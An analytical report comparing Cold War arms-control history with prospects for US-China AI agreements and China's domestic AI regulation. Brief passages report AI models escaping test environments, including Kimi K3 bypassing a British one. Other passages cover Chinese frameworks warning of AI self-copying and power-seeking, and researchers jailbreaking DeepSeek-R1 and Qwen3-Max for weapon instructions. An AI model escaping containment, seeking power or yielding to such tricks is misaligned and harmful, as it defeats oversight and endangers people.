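Halfway through that surge, in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey. Johnson wanted talks on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, an American summary of the meeting, gives a less clear-cut account than the refusal historians often remember. Kosygin objected to limiting defences while leaving both sides free to build more offensive missiles, but said he would agree if the talks covered offensive missiles too. Robert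 McNamara, the American defence secretary, replied that he had meant to include them all along. Two days later Kosygin offered to come back with a delegation of experts, but said he saw no real prospects while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Kosygin may not have had an agreed position to present. In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, discussed the meeting with an American official, according to a record held by the National Security Archive (1967). Dobrynin indicated that the Soviet government had debated missile defence at length, and that opponents of an agreement could make technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. The official took him to mean the military. Dobrynin also thought Johnson was wrong to have McNamara present his case to so many people at lunch, when he could have spoken to Kosygin alone.

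### What changed by 1972

In June 1968, days after the US Senate voted to fund a missile defence system, Moscow announced that it was ready to talk. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. By then the two countries had about the same number of intercontinental missiles.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union | Outcome |
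|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | About 9 atomic bombs | None | Moscow refuses the Baruch Plan |
| 1963 | About 28,000 warheads | About 4,000 warheads | Hotline and Limited Test Ban |
| Autumn 1967 | 1,054 intercontinental missiles | About 720 | No talks on missile limits |
| November 1969 | 1,054 intercontinental missiles | Just over 1,000 | SALT opens |
| May 1972 | Limit of 1,710 missiles on land and submarines | Limit of 2,347 | ABM Treaty and SALT I |
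| November 1974 | Limit of 2,400 missiles and bombers | Limit of 2,400 | Vladivostok framework |

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed three texts in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences, and SALT I, an interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers. The Basic Principles committed the two governments to base their relations on sovereignty, equality and non-interference in each other's internal affairs. This gave the Soviet government the recognition of equal status it had been waiting for. Carnegie Endowment (2021) writes that Soviet leaders felt they had to keep up with the American arsenal to achieve real political equality with Washington.

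The best evidence for the parity view is that Moscow did not hold to Kosygin's conditions. The Vietnam War was still going on when SALT opened, and Brezhnev received Nixon in Moscow in May 1972, two weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. Whatever had really held Moscow back in 1967 no longer did, and the most obvious change was that the Soviet Union had several hundred more missiles. Moscow had never accepted a numerical limit on its missiles while it was clearly behind.

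American missile defence is the most serious rival to parity as an explanation. Wu says the main Soviet worry was that American technology would produce a defence good enough to cancel out Soviet retaliation. In his account, the United States essentially accepted limits on defence in the 1972 accords in exchange for Soviet limits on offensive missiles. That explains why Moscow announced it was ready for talks just after the Senate's vote, when it was close to parity in missiles but hadn't reached it.

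This is close to what the pressure view would predict, since Moscow gave something up because it feared falling behind in a technology where its rival led. Yet fear alone wouldn't have got it much in return. Near-parity gave Moscow something to offer. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 missiles a year and the United States planned to add none, so Washington badly wanted the build-up to stop. Neither side gave up much, since Congress had no intention of paying for a large defence system anyway and the Soviet Union had already passed the American total.

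The split with China is a weaker explanation. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and Nixon visited Beijing three months before he went to Moscow, so Brezhnev had good reason to worry about facing both countries at once. Pillsbury (1975), in *Salt on the Dragon*, found that Chinese media stopped alleging Soviet-American "collusion" after 1968, and that Beijing seemed to want an America strong enough to withstand Soviet pressure. The split may well have hastened the 1972 summit, but it was already years old at the time of the Glassboro meeting, and the border fighting came after Moscow had agreed to talk.

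Satellites made the accords possible, but they don't explain the timing. Each side could count the other's silos from space, so SALT I needed no inspectors. That mattered a great deal to a Soviet government so secretive that its own diplomats didn't know what weapons it had. Wu tells of an American general who brought out a map of Soviet missile sites during the talks. A Soviet general took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation weren't cleared to see such things. But American satellites had been counting Soviet missiles since 1961, eight years before the talks began. Similarly, the fear left by the Cuban missile crisis explains the agreements of 1963 much better than it explains the start of talks in 1969.

 

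We can't rank all these causes from a single case, but near-parity and fear of American defences seem to have worked together, and neither had been enough alone.

The accords also left out the most important new technology, MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. By 1969 the United States had flight-tested them, and the Soviet Union was about to begin its own tests. A ban would have frozen the Soviet Union in second place and ended the United States' lead, and Wu says neither government planned to accept one. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to satisfy American supporters of disarmament without getting a ban, so he suggested first offering Moscow more ambitious limits with a demand for on-site inspection that he knew it would reject. SALT is therefore an awkward model for limiting frontier AI, because the two governments capped missile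 launchers, where they were roughly level, and left alone the newer technology, where one was ahead and the other expected to catch up.

### Who insisted on equality

SALT I let the Soviet Union keep 637 more missiles than the United States, though American bombers and multiple warheads made up for much of the difference. Senator Henry Jackson was furious about the unequal limits. He eventually voted for the agreement, but attached an amendment requiring equality in future negotiations, and Nixon promised him a purge of the government's arms control agency. By early 1974, Wu reports, only four of the agency's 17 senior officials were left.

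The equal ceilings that Brezhnev and Gerald Ford agreed to at Vladivostok in November 1974 followed from Jackson's amendment. Each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The United States, the established power, found it humiliating to sign for less than its rival, even though it was ahead in other ways. Discussions of losing face usually assume that the rising power is the one that loses it. An AI agreement that let China keep more of anything than the United States would probably run into the same trouble in the Senate.

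Jimmy Carter then set the Vladivostok framework aside in the hope of deeper cuts. Wu attributes this partly to Carter's adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanting to outdo Kissinger. The negotiations dragged on until June 1979, when Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone action on the treaty. Détente was over, although both sides went on observing the treaty's limits until 1986.

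### Did parity also end détente?

The parity that brought Moscow to the negotiating table may also have made it bolder elsewhere. The Basic Principles said that seeking one-sided advantage was inconsistent with good relations, but Soviet leaders seem to have taken equality to mean an equal right to act around the world. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told a party congress in 1971 that no important international question could be settled without the Soviet Union. Moscow supported Cuban interventions in Angola in 1975 and Ethiopia in 1977, and it invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

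Political scientists call part of this mechanism the "stability-instability paradox". According to Good Authority, a political science site, rivals whose nuclear arsenals are stalemated worry less about a conflict going nuclear, so they are more likely to start smaller ones. On this argument, near-parity makes an agreement easier to sign but harder to keep, because it encourages behaviour that turns the other side against the agreement.

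It is doubtful how much of détente's collapse this explains. Portugal's African empire fell apart in 1974 and 1975, creating openings that would have tempted Moscow anyway. Moscow probably invaded Afghanistan more out of fear of losing a neighbouring client than out of confidence. Some of the damage also came from American alarm. In the 1970s CIA director George H. W. Bush appointed an outside panel, Team B, which concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war. Wu says this conclusion significantly affected the American debate about détente and SALT II, and that interviews with Soviet officials after the Cold War showed it was wrong.

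Parity may have made Moscow more willing to accept limits while making many Americans less willing to trust Moscow with them. A country that used to be ahead can see parity as decline, even if the country that caught up sees it as equality. National Security Archive (2021) says that in the earlier period neither superpower wanted to be "inferior" and both sought an advantage.

### The concessions that Chinese strategists remember

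The Soviet Union made its deepest concessions later, when it was level in nuclear weapons but falling behind in its economy and much of its technology. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration offered to cancel a planned deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe if Moscow destroyed the ones it had already deployed. Moscow refused, and its delegation walked out of the talks when NATO began its deployment at the end of 1983.

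After coming to power in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions. He agreed to leave British and French missiles out of the count, then to destroy all medium-range missiles on both sides. He also dropped his demand that any agreement be tied to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. The 1987 treaty allowed inspectors onto Soviet soil, which Kissinger had once counted on Moscow to refuse. In 1991 START I set equal limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 launchers and halved the number of the heaviest Soviet missiles.

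This is the best evidence for the pressure view at the top level of concession, where both sides accept verified limits. But the evidence is mixed, because the Soviets first responded to American pressure by walking out, and they made concessions only under Gorbachev, a new leader with different ideas about what his country needed. Policymakers in Washington could hardly have planned on his coming to power.

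It is also the part of the story most likely to discourage Beijing. McGuire says that strategists of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) blame such concessions for Soviet decline, but he doesn't name the texts in which they do so. His report that they distrust arms control in general is easier to confirm. Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China’s Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, report that the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative military text, calls arms control a "struggle". They find that many Chinese analysts see American proposals as a trap to lock in US nuclear superiority, and that this suspicion has hardened. Hiim and Trøan don't mention a Chinese verdict on Soviet concessions, so that claim rests on McGuire's word.

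If PLA strategists do believe it, they have some support from Western scholarship. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union during the START negotiations. Both sides claimed to want stability but defined it differently, and the 1991 treaty reflected the American definition.

Other Chinese readings of the Soviet case are less hostile to arms control. According to a 2018 opinion piece in The Japan Times, Beijing had government think tanks study the Soviet collapse. They put plenty of blame on Gorbachev for not being ruthless enough, but Chinese leaders also pointed to the costly and unwinnable arms race with the United States. Anyone who accepts that second lesson has a reason to want arms limits.

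Wu's reading is the most favourable. He says that a country that concedes too much to get an agreement harms its own security, and that arms control is partly a way to restrict the opponent and steer competition towards one's own strengths, but he treats this as ordinary statecraft that China should learn. He urges Beijing to overcome its fear of arms control, publish the approximate number of its warheads, and start designing the kind of agreement it would want. He also expects that China will have to take part in some form of arms control before long as its military power grows. Wu is an academic writing in a foreign policy journal, and nothing suggests that the PLA shares his view.

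### China's own nuclear record

China has refused nuclear arms talks with Washington for most of its history as a nuclear power, and for a long time it explained this by pointing to its much smaller arsenal. When the Trump administration pressed Beijing to join talks with Russia in 2020, estimates of China's stockpile ran from a little over 200 warheads to 350, while the United States had about 3,800. According to BusinessMirror's *China calls U.S. invite to nuclear arms talks a ploy to derail them* (2020), Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would take part "the next day" if the United States agreed to come down to the Chinese level, but added that he knew this wouldn't happen.

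Taken literally, this is an official stating the parity view. But Fu risked nothing by making the offer, because it required the United States to scrap more than nine-tenths of its warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* lists Beijing's positions more fully. China won't consider reductions before the United States and Russia make them. It supports multilateral treaties such as the ban on all nuclear tests, and it insists that nuclear questions can't be separated from the wider relationship.

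A small nuclear power also had military reasons to stay out of arms control. China's deterrent depends on hiding and moving its weapons, and Wu argues that the on-site inspections in American-Russian treaties are unsuitable for China because they would undermine it. A country with thousands of warheads can show an inspector where some of them are with less risk. China relied more on secrecy because it had so few, so by this reasoning a larger arsenal should make Beijing more open to inspection.

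China's arsenal has since grown from roughly a nineteenth of the American stockpile to a sixth in about six years. According to Zhao, in *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion*, the Pentagon put it at around 200 warheads in 2019 and expects 1,000 by 2030. By 2026 the Pentagon's figure was a little over 600.

Beijing has not become noticeably more willing to negotiate. Washington and Beijing held a round of official arms control consultations in November 2023, but China suspended the consultations in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, Beijing again declined to join disarmament talks, saying its forces were not on the same scale. It has been more comfortable with unofficial contacts. Weeks after the suspension, Liu Chong, a researcher at a Chinese state think tank, described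 the 20-year-old Track II dialogue between American and Chinese experts as an important channel (*CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, 2024).

A sixth is not near-parity, so the parity view could still be right. China in 2026 may be where the Soviet Union was in the mid-1960s, building fast and putting off talks until it has more to bargain with. But Beijing's reasons for putting off talks have changed in a way the parity view doesn't predict.

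Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment who used to work in Beijing, writes in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that Chinese officials used to avoid official talks partly because they feared revealing sensitive information or being taken advantage of by a stronger power. According to Zhao, they now increasingly hint that Washington must first settle the broader political relationship by accepting the legitimacy of China's political system and respecting what Beijing calls its core interests. China has thus demanded more before it will talk as it has grown stronger. Kosygin similarly set conditions concerning Vietnam and the Middle East, although he dropped them within a year or so.

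Zhao doubts that American missile defence or other military threats explain China's nuclear build-up. China didn't expand its arsenal much after Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Hundreds of fixed silos are a poor way to beat missile defences, and many Chinese nuclear experts didn't expect the expansion. Zhao traces the build-up to Xi Jinping, who told missile force commanders to build a "powerful" force within weeks of taking power in 2012, and in 2016 called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status.

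On Zhao's account, Xi expects a more accommodating United States in return. Chinese leaders believe Washington tolerated China's rise while the gap between the two countries was wide and became hostile as it narrowed. They expect Washington to grow more desperate as China gets closer, perhaps to the point of stirring up revolution or starting a war. They think the way out is to get through this period quickly and become so strong that the Americans give up on containment. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports Zhao arguing similarly in 2026 that the build-up came largely from a belief that perceived weakness was inviting American pressure.

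This weakens the parity view in the middle of the range, because a government that thinks near-parity is the most dangerous moment will want to get past it quickly, and a limit signed then would hold it there. According to Wang Jisi, a prominent foreign policy scholar at Peking University whom Zhao quotes, the most common Chinese understanding is that Washington will not change its approach until China's national power exceeds America's, which implies that parity would not be enough.

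Zhao is sceptical of this reasoning because, he writes, nobody in Beijing has explained how more warheads would make Washington relax its economic pressure or stop criticising China's political system. The Soviet arsenal helped prevent a direct war with the United States, but it didn't prevent proxy wars or sanctions. If Beijing comes to the same conclusion, it may lose interest in numbers for their own sake. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the build-up serves Beijing's aim of expanding its power at America's expense, and that China won't give this up for the sake of stability. Zhao thinks both ambition and insecurity drive the build-up, which leaves more room for diplomacy, though he calls the difficulties extraordinarily severe.

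Hiim and Trøan suggest that talks might start among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, because Beijing would find such a discussion harder to ignore. American pressure may backfire, they say, because Chinese leaders would find it politically difficult to give in. They also think Washington would have to be willing to bargain over missile defence. A bargain of that kind worked in 1972. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) recommends smaller steps that each side finds useful for its own reasons, in the hope that keeping these commitments builds confidence over time.

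### Why AI parity would be different

Negotiators could write numerical limits into nuclear treaties because silos and submarines were visible by satellite, but they argued for years about which number to use. Paul Nitze, who left the American SALT delegation in protest at its strategy, complained that the Vladivostok ceilings ignored how much weight each missile could carry. One Soviet missile could lift seven times as much as the main American one. He estimated that equal ceilings would have left the Soviet Union with twice the total carrying capacity of the United States.

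AI capability has no agreed unit, so Artificial Analysis could widen the measured gap in September 2026 just by changing its tests. Computing power is easier to measure, since inspectors could count chips and large data centres are visible by satellite. But a ceiling on chips would be a poor guide to what a country could do with them, particularly if its researchers kept finding ways to get more out of each chip.

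Once each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, a few hundred extra warheads add little. China followed this logic for decades. Its leaders thought it enough that anyone who tried to destroy China would suffer some retaliation, and as late as 2011 outside experts put its arsenal at about 240 warheads. The principle has never worked perfectly. The superpowers together built more than 70,000 warheads, and Xi's expansion suggests that status can drive a buildup beyond military need. But the principle held well enough for governments to agree that nobody could win a nuclear war.

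No one has identified a comparable point for AI. Each improvement in a model makes it more useful for writing software, designing drugs and planning military operations. Hatz lists further differences that critics of the analogy have raised: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies do much of the work, it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she cites, think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" would mean. The superpowers reached a shared idea of nuclear stability only after both had become vulnerable.

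The Soviet Union caught up partly because the United States decided it had enough missiles and stopped building more. In 1967 Soviet planners knew they needed 1,054 intercontinental missiles to match the American force, and that number had not changed when they reached it two years later. Chinese AI companies have no fixed number to aim for, and Kimi K3 slipped down the rankings within two months as American companies released newer models.

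## How China has regulated AI at home when confident and when behind

Beijing has rarely limited its AI work to satisfy a rival, but it has restricted Chinese AI companies many times for its own reasons. It has been stricter in some years than in others, and these changes may show how the government behaves when it feels strong and when it feels behind.

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan trace these changes in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that Chinese leaders loosen control over companies and use technology to drive growth when they think the country is technologically vulnerable, and reassert control when they think it is strong. If they treated foreign agreements the same way, a China near parity would accept limits more readily, as the parity view predicts. But domestic regulation is weak evidence about diplomacy, and the pattern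 at home is less consistent than it first appears.

### Four periods

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan call the years from then until early 2020 the Go-Go Era. Leaders believed China was still catching up, the economy grew by about 6.5 percent a year, and Beijing wrote almost no rules for AI. Chinese startups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when American startups received 38 percent.

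The Crackdown Era ran from 2020 to late 2022. By then, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party thought China had largely caught up with or even passed the United States in key areas of AI. Economic growth fell to 2.3 percent in 2020, the year of the first Covid lockdowns, and rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021. The government stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and crushed the private tutoring industry.

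The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, took charge of regulating AI. Its rule on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, gave users some control over personalised feeds and required platforms to spread "positive energy". Its rule on synthetic media, in force from January 2023, required deepfake services to label their output and register users under their real names. The CAC worried that personalised feeds would push aside the stories that officials wanted people to see, and that fakes would pass for real news.

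OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders that China had fallen behind in AI, and began what Singer and Sheehan call the Catch-Up Era. A month earlier, Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which seemed at the time to threaten the survival of Chinese AI. China's economy grew 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Beijing softened its new rules on generative AI, put off a general AI law, and gave more say to its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC).

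DeepSeek's R1 restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI in early 2025, but the economy stayed weak. Venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and the economy had previously risen and fallen together, so leaders could tell whether to tighten or loosen AI regulation. In early 2025 the two gave leaders reasons for opposite policies, and Singer and Sheehan don't predict which would influence regulation more.

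The four periods include only three changes in policy, and the economy explains them about as well as confidence does. Growth was strong for much of the crackdown and weak when Beijing relented. The crackdown also hit tutoring companies, whose business did not depend on the quality of Chinese AI, and it coincided with Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality and the party's centenary. The best evidence that confidence matters separately comes from the years before 2020, when growth was healthy but the rules were loose. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the economy and confidence had always moved together. The evidence is not strong, though, because AI was new and, as Singer and Sheehan acknowledge, nobody had yet developed a framework for regulating it.

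### The softening of 2023

The generative AI rules are the clearest case of Beijing relaxing its regulation of AI. The CAC published a draft on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. China already knew it was behind, yet Singer and Sheehan call the draft's requirements extraordinarily strict, so feeling behind did not alone make the regulator lenient. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed amendments, while companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied quietly. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in party circles. The final version of July 10 adopted many of the critics' suggestions, and China's weak position probably helped them persuade the regulator.

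Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Comparing it with the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), shows what the critics gained.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
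|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, and services to the public (Article 2) | Exempts anyone who offers no service to the public in China (Article 2) |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Output | Must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
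| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public (Article 6) | Only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Forbidden output | Companies must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Article 15) | No deadline, but companies must also report it to the authorities (Article 14) |
| Overuse | Companies must guard against addiction among all users (Article 10) | Among minors only (Article 10) |
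| Penalties | Adds fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | Adds no fines to those in existing laws (Article 21) |
| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values"; bans subversion, separatism and more (Article 4) | Much the same, but also bans harm to national security and the national image (Article 4) |

The change on training data mattered a great deal because nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true. A developer who had made every reasonable effort could still have broken the draft rules, but that effort was enough under the final version. The exemption in Article 2 was just as important for frontier work. The draft's Chinese wording was ambiguous and may have covered only companies that served the public, but the final version made clear that a laboratory could train whatever it liked, provided it didn't offer the result to the Chinese public.

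Other concessions to the companies were smaller than they look. The largest fine in the draft was under $15,000, and most public chatbots probably still count as services that can shape opinion. Beijing did not meaningfully relax the rules on political content. It dropped the demands that would have slowed development most but kept those that protected its control of information.

The remaining requirements were still heavy. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, developers put thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics to a model before release, and it has to answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Approvals later sped up, from about 14 generative AI services a month in 2023 to about 20 in 2024. The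 yearly totals of 64 and 238 registered services overstate the increase because the rules took effect only in mid-August 2023.

### Tighter rules after DeepSeek

On Singer and Sheehan's account, renewed confidence should have brought renewed control. Beijing did introduce many new measures in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | In force since September 2025 |
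| September 2025 | Safety framework 2.0 | Guidance |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law revised to cover AI | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Rules on companion chatbots | In force since July 2026 |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Issued; mandatory standard in preparation |
| September 2026 | Safety framework 3.0 | Guidance |
| October 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Proposed |
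| November 2026 | General AI law | Promised, with no date |

The companion rules fit the pattern best. They cover chatbots that imitate a human personality, and Singer and Sheehan warned that the draft rules could impose significant new burdens (*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, 2026). Just Security notes that the rules apply to adults as well as minors. Beijing thus revived, for one kind of product, the concern for adult users that it had dropped from the generative AI rules in 2023. It did so in a market that industry estimates put at 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025. According to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*, ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the user-created characters in their main chatbots on July 15, the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had removed its own in June.

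Moonshot released Kimi K3 a day later. The companion rules had deprived large companies of a popular product without affecting the models on which the AI race depends. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* points out that the December draft did not cover products for overseas users or anything companies used internally.

The labelling rules are weaker evidence. The CAC adopted them less than two months after R1, so officials had probably done most of the drafting while China still thought it was behind.

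Beijing also began discussing the most extreme dangers of AI before DeepSeek's R1 raised its confidence, and became more specific about them as its confidence grew. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by Prothom Alo, the first official framework to describe AI escaping human control appeared in September 2024, four months before R1. It said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Chinese scientists and well-connected experts had been raising such risks since before DeepSeek's success, partly through contact with foreign colleagues. Around the time of R1, 16 Chinese companies signed safety commitments much like those companies from around the world had made in Seoul in 2024.

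A simpler explanation for the 2026 guidelines on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, is that agents had become capable enough to cause trouble. The guidelines tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the Reuters report, adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. It quotes a CAC official, Wang Lihong, warning on September 1 about frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems. The warning came after Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment in August and American models did worse in July.

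A government can react to events like these without feeling confident. Trump cancelled an order on AI because he didn't want to endanger the American lead, but two weeks later, in June 2026, he signed a weaker version that created voluntary government testing of new models. Better models give any government more to regulate, so the growth of Chinese rules doesn't by itself show that confidence caused it.

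TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows how officials combine the two aims. TC260 is a national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. The framework's preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might develop faster than people can foresee or control. A few lines later, it makes promoting innovation the "first priority". The framework also treats safety more broadly than most American proposals do. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, it counts threats to ideological security and supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls among the risks of AI. A Chinese negotiator could therefore cite the framework to call an American chip restriction a safety problem.

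The proposed Chinese export controls are the measure most directly tied to success. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they would restrict transfers abroad of core technology from models that were trained on sensitive data and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Chinese models could hardly have ranked that high a few years earlier. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The controls would limit who can obtain a powerful model but would still leave companies free to build one.

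Plans for a general AI law have followed the cycle more closely, at least in official statements. Experts discussed one during the crackdown, Beijing shelved it after ChatGPT, and in 2026 officials promised to speed it up. Progress has been slow. The State Council's plan, translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), called in May for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws it scheduled for submission to the legislature was an AI law. The NDRC repeated the promise on November 3, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no unified national AI law.

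By then the capability gap had widened again, and the NDRC paired its promise with relief for companies. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports plans for transition periods, lighter compliance burdens and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules. On November 26 the National Data Administration published draft rules meant to encourage AI innovation by making data easier to use, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). Singer and Sheehan's theory would predict some loosening here. But the NDRC has advocated growth since 2023, and the gap had been widening for only a few weeks, too short a time to produce new policy.

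China issued more AI rules as its models improved, and it tightened them in some areas, most of all for consumer products and the flow of technology out of the country. The rules in force put almost no limit on how powerful a model a Chinese company may train.

### Whether the rules make models safer

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued in late 2025 that outsiders should judge Chinese regulation by the failures they can observe. With a simple, well-known trick, Colville's group got dangerous instructions about drugs and weapons from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max within about five minutes. OpenAI had blocked that trick long before, and closed the group's accounts after one attempt. Colville also notes that an expert commentary on the CAC's 2025 framework described it as partly intended to gain international trust so that Chinese AI could expand abroad.

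These were informal tests of two models, and people also find ways around the safeguards of American models. But the results are not surprising, because Chinese regulators test models on political topics such as Taiwan, and a model can pass those tests and still help someone make a weapon.

Sheehan is more favourable, writing in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026) that China built the world's most detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. He credits flexible technical standards, and regulators who learned the technology through years of meetings with companies. He attributes China's catching up to talent and engineering, and doesn't claim that regulation helped. He thinks that more capital and computing power have since restored some of the American advantage.

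This addresses the complaint that regulation is too expensive, but Colville's complaint is that it doesn't work. Regulation could be both affordable and ineffective. Rules about political content and labels may be affordable partly because they don't interfere much with a model's most dangerous or most valuable abilities. If so, Beijing's willingness to impose them is weak evidence that it would accept limits on those abilities.

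### From regulators to negotiators

Beijing can adopt a domestic rule without losing face or admitting foreign inspectors, and can change it whenever it likes, as it did in 2023 to companies' benefit. An agreement with Washington would lack these advantages, but it would also bind American companies. Beijing might therefore accept a limit in a treaty that it would never impose on Chinese companies alone, so its domestic record could either overstate or understate its willingness to make an agreement.

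China's domestic record helps show whether Beijing objects to limits themselves or to being seen to accept them from Washington. Chinese regulators haven't slowed frontier development on their own authority, and their 2023 rules exempt research. If Beijing objected only to being seen to accept limits from Washington, its regulators might have quietly slowed development themselves. So Beijing probably resists pacing at least partly because it doesn't want to slow its own AI development.

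Beijing's behaviour in 2023 fits poorly with the pressure view. Chinese leaders were about as frightened for their AI industry as they have ever been, and they responded by loosening the rules. McGuire could reply that the United States had not offered to match any limits China accepted. That is fair, but a government that regards falling behind as the greatest threat to its security seems unlikely to accept a pause that keeps it behind.

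Confidence has also made Beijing more secretive. According to Singer and Sheehan, after R1 officials reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, some of the company's staff gave up their passports, and leading AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States. The proposed export controls would add to this secrecy. A government that guards its best models as state secrets will find shared testing harder to accept, even if it regulates its own companies strictly.

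Beijing has been more willing to send people to talks. In February 2025, weeks after R1, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American testing bodies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself or impose binding safety duties on Chinese developers. They think the government backed it mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Supporters of the parity view can cite this as a case of success making Beijing more forthcoming, but only on the least demanding kind of concession.

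Sheehan doubts that concessions are the right goal. He expects the most important safety decisions to be made inside each country, out of self-interest, and argues that safety work done half-heartedly to please a rival, or in exchange for chips, won't succeed. Even so, some domestic rules could make an agreement easier to carry out. In November the NDRC said that AI developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Triolo thinks the incident channel with Washington needs a similar reporting duty.

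## What Beijing has agreed to in AI talks with Washington, 2023 to 2026

Beijing's AI promises to Washington are fewer and much vaguer than its domestic AI rules, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. None of the promises limits what a Chinese company may build. Since 2023 Beijing has agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warnings about dangerous incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it has also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

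| Date and place | How the gap looked | What Washington wanted | What Beijing accepted | Level of concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | China clearly behind | A joint statement on the risks of frontier AI, with Britain as host | The statement | 1 (talks) |
| November 2023, Woodside | China clearly behind | Official talks on AI | Official talks | 1 (talks) |
| May 2024, Geneva | China behind and short of chips | A technical discussion of extreme risks | One meeting, at which it pressed for chips | 1 (talks) |
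| November 2024, Lima | China behind, two months before DeepSeek's R1 | Human control over any use of nuclear weapons | The same | 3 (declarations on use) |
| May 2026, Beijing | About eight months | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A government dialogue | 1 (talks) |
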